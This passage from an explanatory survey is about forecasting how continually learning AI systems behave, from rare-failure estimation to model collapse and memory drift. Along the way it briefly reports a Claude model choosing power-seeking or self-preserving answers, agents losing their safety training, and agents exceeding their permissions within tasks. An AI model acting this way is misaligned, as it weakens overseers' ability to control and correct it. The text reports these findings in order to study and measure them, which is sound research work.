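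This result is encouraging for forecasts from one release to the next, because it suggests that users don't change their conversations much in response to a slightly better model. Williams and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to a model with new abilities, which people would use for new things. The method also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how a user would react to that reply.

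### Behaviours too rare to appear in a test

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures before anyone has seen one, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model's answers vary, so the same query may produce a harmful answer once in a million attempts. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for many queries and study how the highest values grow as the number of queries increases.

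For each n, let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that −log p(n) often falls by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one query in 100 has a probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The negative logarithms are 13.8 and 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases in n give 6.1 and 4.1, so the highest probability among 100,000 queries should be about 1.7%. The method fits this trend to the ten riskiest queries in the test.

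Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude models, with queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, which included test sets as small as 100 queries, 72% of the forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest few, underestimated it 72% of the time. They also forecast how often a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would lead Claude to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

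All of this assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new uses for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, using a method that takes less compute to measure each query's risk. The study used 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each, with 30% for making the forecast and 70% for checking it. If the split ignored which paraphrases belonged together, nearly every query in the 70% had a paraphrase in the 30%, which would make the forecast much easier than forecasting risk on real users' queries.

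The model must also stay the same, since another round of reinforcement learning can change every elicitation probability. In the example above, suppose further training raises the one-in-1,000 value from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 and leaves the one-in-100 value unchanged. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries then rises from 1.7% to about 18%. A developer would need to remeasure the riskiest queries after each round, even if the average rate of harmful answers had barely changed.

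## What can be forecast about agents that generate their own training tasks?

The language models in the previous section practised on a fixed list of problems. Other agents train on tasks that a program generates or selects as they learn, so the mix of tasks also depends on how training has gone. This covariate shift is deliberate, because a good curriculum avoids tasks that are impossible or that the agent has mastered.

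### How a generator chooses tasks

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced a method called PAIRED, which selects tasks by regret. An agent's regret in an environment is the difference between the most it could have earned there and what it did earn. The maximum is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, for comparison. The agent that the developer actually wants is the protagonist. In the main experiment, both have to find a goal in a maze of which they see only a small part at a time. Each round has four steps:

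1. A generator network builds a maze by placing the agent, the goal and then the obstacles one by one.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the maze several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the generator and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it.

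Suppose reaching the goal quickly earns 0.9. The regret is 0 if the goal is walled in, because both agents earn 0, and also if the maze is trivial, because both earn 0.9. The generator gains only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. Because faster solutions earn more, it gains most from the easiest of these. As the protagonist learns to solve them, the generator has to build harder ones.

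Dennis and colleagues tested agents on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, protagonists trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose generator simply minimised their score and 0% for agents trained on random mazes. In another, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%. Each figure comes from only five training runs with ten trials each, so the percentages are uncertain.

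The method also has a theoretical guarantee. If no player can improve, and the generator and antagonist together are playing as well as they can against the protagonist, the protagonist's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret. The theorem doesn't show that training reaches this point.

An agent's success rate on self-generated training tasks is a poor measure of its progress. If the generator keeps finding mazes that the agent solves about half the time, the rate stays near 50% however much the agent improves. To measure progress, a forecaster needs a separate, fixed set of tasks.

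### A curriculum with too much ice

Suppose a delivery agent chooses between a fast route and a slow one without seeing whether the fast one is icy. The fast route earns 10 when dry and −30 when icy, and the slow route always earns 5. The fast route is icy 10% of the time in deployment, but the curriculum makes it icy 50% of the time so that the agent can practise on ice.

In use, the fast route would earn 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 per trip on average. In training it earns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10, so the agent learns to take the slow route. A forecast that this agent will earn 5 per trip is correct, even though the agent takes the route that earns less in use.

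Weighting the training results corrects the error, as in weighted conformal prediction. A dry trip gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and an icy one 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted average for the fast route is 0.5 × 1.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 30 = 6.

The correction requires knowing both frequencies. The fast route is better only if fewer than 12.5% of roads are icy, so an estimate of 13% instead of 10% would reverse the choice. The frequency of icy roads in the curriculum also changes during training, and the weights have to change with it. The weights also don't account for new skill. If practice reduces the loss on ice from 30 to 10, the fast route will earn 8 in use, but the weighted average of the old trips will still be 6.

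Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this kind of shift curriculum-induced covariate shift. They show that if the curriculum includes every condition that occurs in use, the shift can change the best policy only when it affects something the agent can't determine from what it has observed. If the delivery agent could see the ice, it would take the fast route when the road was dry and the slow one when it was icy, whatever the mix of roads in training.

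### Correcting the curriculum

The simplest correction is to draw the hidden conditions at their real frequency and let the curriculum control everything else. Jiang and colleagues tried this in a game where an agent crosses up to eight rooms and then eats an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is right in each level, and the agent gets no clue which. The apple is right 70% of the time, and the reward for a correct choice is 3 for the apple and 10 for the banana. The average reward is 3.0 for always choosing the banana and 2.1 for always choosing the apple.

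The experiments used Prioritized Level Replay, which keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them. Without the correction, which draws the correct fruit at its real frequency, the curriculum kept changing which fruit was usually right, because this produced more regret. Agents trained this way did worse than agents trained on random levels, which earned only about 1.0. With the correction, the curriculum still increased the number of rooms as the agent improved, and the agent learned to solve more complex layouts.

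This correction can make ice so rare in training that the agent hardly ever practises driving on it. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, which lets the curriculum choose icy roads but changes what the agent learns from them. At each step, a second simulator copies the car's position and motion, then resamples the hidden ice according to how likely ice would be in real use, given everything that has happened on the drive so far. The agent learns from the reward and the next state in this second simulator. It can therefore practise in the difficult situations that icy roads cause while learning to judge each action by the real odds. The method requires a simulator that can start from any state, and the real frequency of ice has to be known.

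The researchers tested the methods in a racing simulator with invisible ice. The assumed real distribution had ice on about 6% of the track on average. The table shows each method's average score over ten training runs, on simulated Formula 1 tracks that the agents had never seen.

| Ice on the test track | Random training tracks | Replay, no correction | Replay, ice at real frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
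| Real distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Under the real distribution, the two corrected methods did equally well. But on tracks with 40% ice, which are rare under that distribution, SAMPLR scored more than twice as much as the other method. A developer who compared only their average scores in ordinary conditions would have had no reason to forecast this gap.

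Jiang and colleagues introduce the problem with a self-driving car that sees too much ice in training and becomes too cautious, but in their experiment the uncorrected curriculum showed the agent too little ice. They suggest that dry tracks allow higher scores and therefore larger regrets. A forecaster has to measure what a curriculum selects, since this can't be reliably inferred from its purpose.

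### Open-endedness

A curriculum with a fixed set of mazes or tracks eventually runs out of new challenges, but an open-ended system never does. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if the sequence of things it produces is both novel and learnable. These things may be designs, game strategies or successive versions of an agent.

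The observer fits a forecasting model to the products up to time t and uses it to predict a later product T. Let ℓ(t, T) be the error of that prediction. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

However badly the model predicts one product, it will predict some later product worse. The system is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

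A system is learnable if seeing more of its history always improves the prediction of a given product. A television that shows random noise is learnable but not novel, because the observer soon learns the distribution and later noise is no harder to predict. Constantly switching the television to arbitrary new channels makes it novel but not learnable, because the old channels carry no information about the next one.

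The definition implies that the expected error of a forecasting model fixed today will keep reaching new highs, although it may fall in between and need not grow without limit. It doesn't imply that a model which keeps learning will improve, because learnability compares two models on the same product rather than following a model as it is updated and tested on later products. The table gives three formulas for the expected error that satisfy both inequalities.

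| Expected error ℓ(t, T) | Model fixed at t = 10, on products 20, 100 and 1,000 | Model refitted after every product, on the same products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − t/T | 0.5, 0.9, 0.99 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.001 |
| T − t | 10, 90, 990 | 1, 1, 1 |
| T(T − t) | 200, 9,000, 990,000 | 20, 100, 1,000 |

The refitted model improves in the first row, stays the same in the second and gets worse in the third. It beats the fixed model in every row, which is all the definition guarantees.

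The fixed model also fails by definition, because a system it kept predicting well wouldn't count as open-ended. Its failure therefore provides no information about any actual system. No finite record is enough to establish whether a system is novel in this sense, because a later product may always be harder to predict.

The systems that Hughes and colleagues discuss seem to be open-ended only for a while. DeepMind's agent AdA trained on a curriculum drawn from 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to the limits of the task space and the agent's network. They argue that language models trained on a fixed dataset aren't open-ended at all, for the same reason that the noisy television isn't.

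Open-endedness also depends on what the observer predicts. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaZero, as open-ended for human experts because it kept finding strategies that surprised them and that they could learn from. An observer who knew perfect play and predicted only AlphaGo's results against it would find nothing novel. Similarly, a rating curve like those for Hex may remain accurate while the agents' moves become harder to predict.

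### Language models that write their own problems

Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on problems that the models write themselves. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used one model both to propose programming tasks and to solve them. The model writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits several examples.

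Python checks every answer, and the solver earns a reward for each correct one. The proposer earns nothing if all or none of the solver's attempts succeed, and otherwise earns 1 minus the success rate. It therefore earns more for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts (0.875) than for one the solver gets right half the time (0.5), although Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty.

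"Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data" reports results for code-specialised versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on tasks they generated themselves. Average scores across coding and maths benchmarks rose from 35.0 to 40.7 for the model with 3 billion parameters, from 40.2 to 50.4 for the 7-billion model, and from 40.1 to 53.3 for the 14-billion model. Gains increased with model size within this family, but Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, improved only from 16.0 to 19.2.

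Some results would have been hard to predict from the training tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model practised only on code, but its maths average rose by 15.2 points and its coding average by 5.0. The models often wrote step-by-step plans as comments in their programs. The Llama model occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning and called an "uh-oh moment". A forecast of benchmark scores would not have covered either behaviour.

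Most maths problems have no program that computes the right answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a majority vote instead. Two copies of a model, a questioner and a solver, take turns training. The questioner gets the most reward for problems on which half of the solver's attempts give the most common answer, and it loses reward for problems worded like others in the same batch. The solver then trains on problems with intermediate agreement, using its own majority answer as the label.

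These labels become less accurate as the questioner improves. According to *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026), R-Zero's estimated label accuracy fell from 79% to 63%. For VisPlay, a similar method for models that also read images, it fell from 72% to 61% over three rounds.

### A collapse after early gains

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, ran R-Zero for ten rounds on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Its average over seven maths benchmarks rose from 46.2 to 49.1 by round three, then fell to 34.6 by round ten. A linear extrapolation from the first three rounds would have predicted about 56 for round ten. Reporting only the best round, as is usual, would also have hidden the fall.

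Part of the cause was that many problems left out a condition, contradicted themselves or otherwise had no proper answer. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, judge random samples of 200 problems. It judged 76.5% valid in round one but only 39.5% in round five. Among the round-five problems that passed R-Zero's filter for intermediate agreement, only 27.6% were valid. These figures imply that an invalid problem in round five was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass. The filter can't distinguish a hard problem from one that makes no sense, because a solver's answers can disagree on either.

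Li and colleagues tested whether invalid problems hurt a model's performance by training the same model on two sets of 1,273 problems. Both sets contained the same 766 valid problems, and the remaining 507 were invalid in one set and repaired in the other. The model trained on the repaired set reached an average score of 49.9. The model trained on the set with invalid problems reached 46.5, barely above its score before training.

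The problems also became repetitive. By round five, the five most common types made up 69% of the solver's training problems, up from 17% in round one. The penalty for repetition compares wording, so the questioner could avoid it by rephrasing the same exercise. *R-Diverse* (2026) notes that the penalty also applies only within the current batch, so a questioner can return to problem types from earlier rounds, much as self-play can cycle through old strategies.

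Li and colleagues' method, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid problems, using examples that GPT-5.6 Sol labelled. It then penalises the questioner for writing invalid problems, and uses a frozen copy of the original model to check for repeated problems.

| Measure | R-Zero | R-Quest |
|---|---|---|
| Best average maths score | 49.1 (round 3) | 51.9 (round 10) |
| Average maths score in round 10 | 34.6 | 51.9 |
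| Valid problems in round 1 | 76.5% | 88.0% |
| Valid problems in round 10 | 49.0% | at least 94.5% |
| Correct majority answers to valid problems in round 10 | 2.1% | 54.7% |
| Share of the five most common types in round 5 | 69.0% | 24.0% |

By round ten, only about 1% of R-Zero's problems were both valid and correctly labelled. GPT-5.6 Sol provided R-Quest's examples of invalid problems and also judged the results, which may favour R-Quest on the validity measure, but the benchmark scores don't depend on that judge. When the researchers removed the validity check, scores collapsed late in training. Removing the repetition check led to a milder decline, and scores stayed above the starting point.

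Halfway through the R-Zero run, a check of 200 problems would have shown that most were invalid. Such checks can warn of trouble, but nobody knows how to use them to calculate when a score will start to fall. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) notes that there is still no unified account of why these training loops degrade.

Collapse isn't inevitable. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports that a model trained on visual problems was still improving in its fifth and last round, although five rounds are few. Other methods keep part of the loop fixed or connect it to an outside source of information. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (Deng, Wang and Wang, 2026) trains only the solver and uses the solver's results to select among tasks from a frozen model. It reaches reasoning scores similar to R-Zero's in less than half the training time. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the models use a search engine to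 write and answer questions. Longer runs are needed to show whether these changes prevent a late collapse.

### Would open-ended systems be safer or more dangerous?

Dennis and colleagues argue that automatically generated environments could reveal a system's failures before deployment. The attack on KataGo supports the general idea, since a trained adversary found a weakness that ordinary games had not exposed. But a generator can vary only the features that its developer let it control. A generator guided by PAIRED's estimate of regret is also not rewarded for finding failures that the antagonist shares, because the estimated regret is zero when both agents misjudge the same situation. Several Go programs had the same weakness as KataGo, so shared failures do occur.

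A search that finds failures doesn't measure how often they will happen in use. If a generator looks for difficult cases and the agent fails in 50 out of 100, the failure rate in use could still be one in a million. Estimating that rate requires knowing how common each case is in use.

Hughes and colleagues see open-endedness as a source of risk, but they also argue that humanity will need open-ended invention to manage the risks of superhuman AI. Open-ended systems are unpredictable by design and often have no clear objective that a developer could adjust, and people may not understand their products well enough to oversee them. Hughes and colleagues add that a system whose products people can no longer understand isn't open-ended for those people, because it has stopped being learnable. But that only changes the label, and such a system could still produce things that nobody can oversee.

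There is already some evidence of the risk. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites an experiment in which an isolated group of self-training agents gradually lost their safety training, and another in which a single agent's accumulated experience weakened its limits on unsafe behaviour.

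## Does a forecast last while an agent keeps learning?

A developer can stop any of the training loops described so far and test the resulting version, but an agent that keeps learning during use has no final version. A test measures the agent as it was at the time, and the next update changes the agent. A tester can freeze the agent to run a longer test and measure that version more precisely, but once learning resumes, people will be using later versions.

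In some environments, an agent that stops learning will always do worse than one that continues. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) formalises this idea using a set of fixed behaviours, called a basis, such as all the possible settings of a neural network's weights. A learning rule selects one of these behaviours after each new experience. An agent is a continual learner if, whatever happens, it never settles on one behaviour forever. A problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if all the best available agents are continual learners.

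In one of their examples, an agent moves around a grid that switches between ten layouts of walls and rewards. The grid has a 0.1% chance of switching at every step, and the agent can't see which layout is current. The researchers compared two versions of Q-learning, one that kept updating at a constant rate and one that gradually reduced its updates to zero. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward on average. A forecast based on its current policy would soon be out of date, since a layout has only a 37% chance of lasting another 1,000 steps.

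The definition depends on the choice of basis. If we count the whole learning program as a single fixed behaviour, the agent never changes. This is useful to a forecaster, who may be unable to predict next month's policy but can still study the results of the program that produces it. However, Abel and colleagues prove that no general procedure can determine from the program's code whether the agent will settle.

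### When long-run averages are predictable

Suppose we treat the agent, its memory and the environment as one system whose next state depends only on its current state and chance. In the grid example, the state consists of the layout, the agent's position and the values it has learned. If there are finitely many states and the system can get from any of them to any other, the average reward converges to the same number in every run. Unless the system cycles with a fixed period, it also settles into a stationary process, in which the probability of each state stays constant. The average reward is therefore predictable in the long run even if the policy never stops changing.

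For example, suppose the agent needs 100 steps to adapt after each switch, earning nothing during that time and 1 per step afterwards. At a random moment, the chance that the last switch was at least 100 steps ago is 0.999¹⁰⁰, so the long-run average is about 0.905 per step. A short test between switches would probably give an average of 1 per step.

If the system can enter states it can't leave, the long-run average may differ from run to run. A robot that breaks its leg may earn nothing from then on, while an identical but luckier robot keeps working. We can't tell from a long record of the working robot how often robots like it break.

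A growing memory can prevent the average from settling, because the system never returns to an earlier state. For example, an agent might count its steps and earn 1 per step in steps 1 to 10, nothing in steps 11 to 100, 1 per step in steps 101 to 1,000, and so on. Its average is 91% after 1,000 steps, 9% after 10,000 and 91% again after 100,000. The agent needs unlimited memory because its step count keeps gaining digits. If an agent instead grows more skilled and eventually stops improving, its average still converges, but a record from before that point underestimates the long-run average.

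Real computers have finite memories, so the convergence result may technically apply to them. But a megabyte of memory can be in 2^8,000,000 states, and an agent might not revisit any of them while it is in use.

The usual tests in reinforcement learning avoid these problems by returning the agent and environment to a starting state after each episode. Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that episodic benchmarks conflict with the aims of continual learning, as does measuring success by the expected sum of rewards. Resets are a problem for forecasters because they remove the accumulated history that may make the agent behave differently later.

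### Networks that lose the ability to learn

The long-run average in the grid example is predictable only if the agent adapts to its thousandth layout as well as to its tenth. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that standard neural networks often learn later tasks less well than earlier ones. Losing plasticity, the ability to learn new things, is different from forgetting, which means doing worse on old tasks.

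The main test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then had to distinguish two classes, such as cats and houses. The same network then trained on another pair, and the tasks did not get harder on average. Networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did only slightly better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers, or did worse. At some learning rates, accuracy rose before it fell, so a forecaster who extrapolated the early trend would have been further off than one who assumed no change.

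In another test, the researchers added image classes five at a time and compared the network with one retrained from scratch on the same classes. The older network was better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and was 5% less accurate at 100.

A simulated four-legged robot, called an ant, showed the same loss when its own behaviour was the only source of shift. It learned to walk using PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on a floor with constant friction. Average reward rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant was failing in every episode. A sigmoid like the one Khatri and colleagues fitted to their language models would have missed the collapse. These results are averages over 30 runs, so the forecast would have been wrong about typical performance as well as rare failures.

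Inside the declining networks, many units became inactive, others came to duplicate one another, and the weights kept growing. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces a few of the least useful units as training goes on:

1. Estimate each unit's usefulness from a running average of its activity multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights.
2. Leave new units alone for a set number of updates, so that they have time to become useful.
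3. Replace the least useful of the older units at a very low rate. In the last layer of the network for the 100-class test, this meant about one unit in every 200 updates.
4. Give the new unit random incoming weights, and set its outgoing weights to zero so that the network's output doesn't suddenly change.

Networks using this method kept their ability to learn through 5,000 ImageNet tasks. The method, combined with a small penalty on large weights, also kept the ant improving through a run of 50 million steps. The penalty alone was enough on ImageNet, but some popular techniques, such as the Adam optimiser, made the loss of plasticity worse. The researchers chose each method's settings by their average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks, which a developer couldn't know in advance.

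Other groups have found related effects. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, cites evidence of a "primacy bias" in reinforcement learning, where early learning harms later learning. Studies listed in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) offer several explanations for loss of plasticity, including inactive units and changes in the curvature of the loss. Without an agreed cause, it is hard to know which early measurement would warn of a decline. It is also unclear how far the results apply to large language models, because Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of them too expensive.

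### Models trained on their own output

A model can also lose information when each generation learns from samples of the previous one. Suppose we fit a normal distribution to 100 numbers, draw 100 new numbers from the fitted distribution, fit another to those, and so on. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance divides the sum of squared deviations by n, the number of samples, so on average it is only (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or 99% here. After 100 generations, about 37% of the variance remains on average.

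The standard correction divides by n − 1 instead. The average variance across runs then stays at 100%, but the variance in each run still shrinks to zero. The table compares the average with the median run.

| Generation | Average, dividing by n | Median, dividing by n | Average, dividing by n − 1 | Median, dividing by n − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 100% | 90% |
| 100 | 37% | 13% | 100% | 36% |
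| 1,000 | 0.004% | below 0.000001% | 100% | 0.004% |

After 1,000 generations, extremely rare runs with enormous variance keep the corrected average at 100%. Because a developer usually has only one run, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that researchers should define collapse by what happens in a single sequence of models.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give an even simpler example, a coin that starts with a 20% chance of heads. If each generation estimates this chance from tosses of the previous generation's coin, every run ends with a coin that always lands the same way. The coin always lands tails in 80% of runs and heads in the other 20%, so the average chance of heads across runs stays at 20%, although no run ends with a coin that has a 20% chance.

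Suresh and colleagues also calculated how fast words disappear from a model of word frequencies. By their formula, a word that occurs once in a large original text has about a 16% chance of surviving ten generations, while one that occurs 100 times is almost certain to survive. Rare events therefore disappear long before the average changes much. For normal distributions, collapse takes on the order of n generations, where n is the number of samples in each generation, so with billions of samples it would take a very long time.

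In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. They had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured each model's perplexity on real text, which is lower when a model predicts better. Training on Wikipedia lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on generated text, had higher perplexity. These models increasingly produced text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also a few passages that it would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, performance got only slightly worse.

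Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that most of these studies discard the old data at every generation, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. The models got worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data. When the new output was instead added to the original stories and all the earlier output, the models did as well as the first generation or better.

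In linear regression, if new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after 100 generations is 100 times the first generation's error. If the data accumulate, generation i adds at most 1/i² as much as the first, and the total never exceeds about 1.6 times the first generation's error. Enlarging the dataset doesn't limit the total this way unless the original data are kept. With purely synthetic datasets that grow at the same rate, generation i adds about 1/i as much as the first, so the total is roughly 5 times the first generation's error after 100 generations and keeps growing.

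Accumulation only partly protected the image models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on photographs of faces. The models' error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the "original" data were already synthetic.

### The dispute over model collapse

Both groups found that original data limit the damage. They disagree mainly about which set-up is realistic and what counts as collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, a measure of an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.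 In an earlier version of Shumailov and colleagues' language experiment, perplexity also levelled off, at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can avoid the most catastrophic scenarios through practices they already follow, but that the loss of rare kinds of data is a real threat.

At the end of 2025, the field still had no general definition of collapse, according to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025). The paper also cites findings that larger models and datasets can make collapse worse, so a forecaster can't assume that results from small models show the worst case.

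More recent theory focuses on where synthetic data come from rather than whether they cause collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that train on one another's output. Whether a model collapses depends on whether unstable sources feed into its data, directly or through other models. A model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that generates the data is stable.

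An agent that learns from its own experience and keeps only its most recent data resembles the replacement case, except that its environment adds new information. The theorems above would apply directly only if the agent learned from nothing but its own output.

### When an agent's actions change its environment

Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, consider a robot that can walk or run to complete a daily task. Walking earns a reward of 8 and running earns 10, but running wears out the motors, which lowers all future rewards. If each day of running lowers them by 1%, running still earns more than walking on any given day, but after 48 days a robot that always runs has earned less in total than one that always walks.

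Suppose a developer has records of a robot that mostly walked and wants to forecast the rewards of one that mostly runs. Running causes more wear than walking, so the average of past rewards is too high a forecast. Extending the trend in past rewards also gives too high a forecast, because that trend reflects the wear from mostly walking.

If an environment can change in any way at all, no useful forecast is possible. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that the environment changes but the way it changes stays the same. More precisely, a policy's performance in the next episode depends only on its current performance, the policy in use and chance, according to a fixed rule. An extended version uses several past episodes. Their method, OPEN, learns this rule without modelling the motors:

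1. Estimate how well the new policy would have done in each past episode. The method gives more weight to records of actions that the new policy would have chosen more often than the old one did.
2. Reweight the records again to estimate how performance would have changed from one episode to the next if the new policy had been causing the wear.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the next episode's performance from the current one.
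4. Apply the curve repeatedly to forecast later episodes.

The estimates from step 1 are very noisy, and noise in the input of a regression makes a relation look weaker than it is. Suppose that performance keeps 99% of its value each day, but the noise is as large as the performance itself (in mean square). Ordinary regression would estimate about 50%, and the developer would forecast that performance halves every day. OPEN corrects for this by first predicting each day's estimate from the previous day's. The previous estimate is related to today's true performance but uncorrelated with the error in today's estimate, so this step filters out the noise. If the rule is linear, the estimated rule converges to the correct one as the number of episodes grows.

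The researchers tested OPEN in four simulations, with 30 trials of each: the robot, a car whose engine weakens with use, a diabetes patient whose body changes over time, and a fleet of air ambulances that wear out while demand for them varies. Methods that ignored change became more biased as change sped up, and a method designed only for outside change also did worse than OPEN. But when the environment changed quickly, OPEN's forecasts sometimes varied a lot from trial to trial.

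OPEN gives a single number without an interval, and Chandak and colleagues say that using it unmodified in safety-critical settings would be irresponsible. OPEN also fails if damage has no visible effect until the motor breaks, because past performance then shows no sign of the breakdown.

A forecaster might apply the same idea by fitting a rule to the past performance of an agent that keeps learning. This could go wrong in a case like the ant's. The ant's reward passed through the same levels while rising and while collapsing, so its current reward alone could not determine what came next. Several past values would show whether the reward was rising or falling, but not when the rise would end.

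### Agents with lasting memory

Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before release, but an agent built on the model can still change during use if it stores notes about past tasks and reads them later. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) defines memory drift as this stored knowledge gradually departing from the truth. One cause is repeated summarising, where each summary loses some detail and the next builds on what is left, much as in the recursive training described above.

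*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how stored memories affect an agent's use of software tools. The researchers compared agents with biased memories to agents with neutral ones, to exclude the effect of simply having memories. Biased memories made tool use worse in every model tested. The effect also appeared when the agent acquired the memories through conversation and a separate memory system decided what to keep. Even a small share of biased memories could produce nearly the full effect.

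Biased memories could make a forecast from a new agent much too optimistic. Suppose an agent fails at 1% of tasks with a neutral memory and at 6% once it has stored a biased one, and that each session has a 1% chance of adding a biased memory. After 100 sessions, 63% of agents would have at least one, and the average failure rate would be about 4.2%. A test on the day of release would give 1%. The developer could forecast the rise by testing agents with neutral and biased memories, but would also need to know how often real use produces biased ones.

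*DriftGuard* (2026) proposes a way to trace such changes to particular memories. It compares paired runs to estimate how a memory affects the agent's next action, security and task success. These estimates can explain a change in behaviour, but they don't predict which memories the agent will acquire.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses "drift" to mean agents exceeding their permissions within a task, not changes in their behaviour over months. It measures how often this happens, and the rates were stable, with a standard deviation below 0.02 across four repetitions for every model. Among tasks where an agent overstepped at least once, it did so in about 83% to 86% of attempts on average. So for a frozen agent, past rates are a good guide to future rates on the same tasks, and a tester learns more from adding new tasks than from repeating old ones.

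*Agent Drift* (2026) reports detectable drift after a median of 73 interactions and a decline that speeds up later. But these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they depend on how the simulation's designers expected agents to change. Published measurements of real agents from release tests through months of use seem to be rare, and without them a developer has little basis for estimating how long a test result will remain valid.

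## How can a forecast about a learning system be tested and kept valid?

Even without published figures on how long test results stay valid, a developer can check a forecast before relying on it and monitor it afterwards. Suppose a company's agent decides refund requests and retrains every Sunday on the week's cases. The company wants to claim that the agent wrongly refuses at most 1% of requests. It should first define the claim, then backtest it, count comparable training runs, test for feedback, and recalibrate and monitor the forecast.

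### Define the forecast and when it lapses

The forecast could be about this week's version, about the agent through many retrainings, or about any agent that the same training recipe would produce. A forecast about this week's version expires on Sunday. One about the agent through many retrainings can last longer, but the company has to list the changes that would end it, such as a new tool or a new kind of customer. The company also has to name who sends the requests and who decides whether a refusal was wrong.

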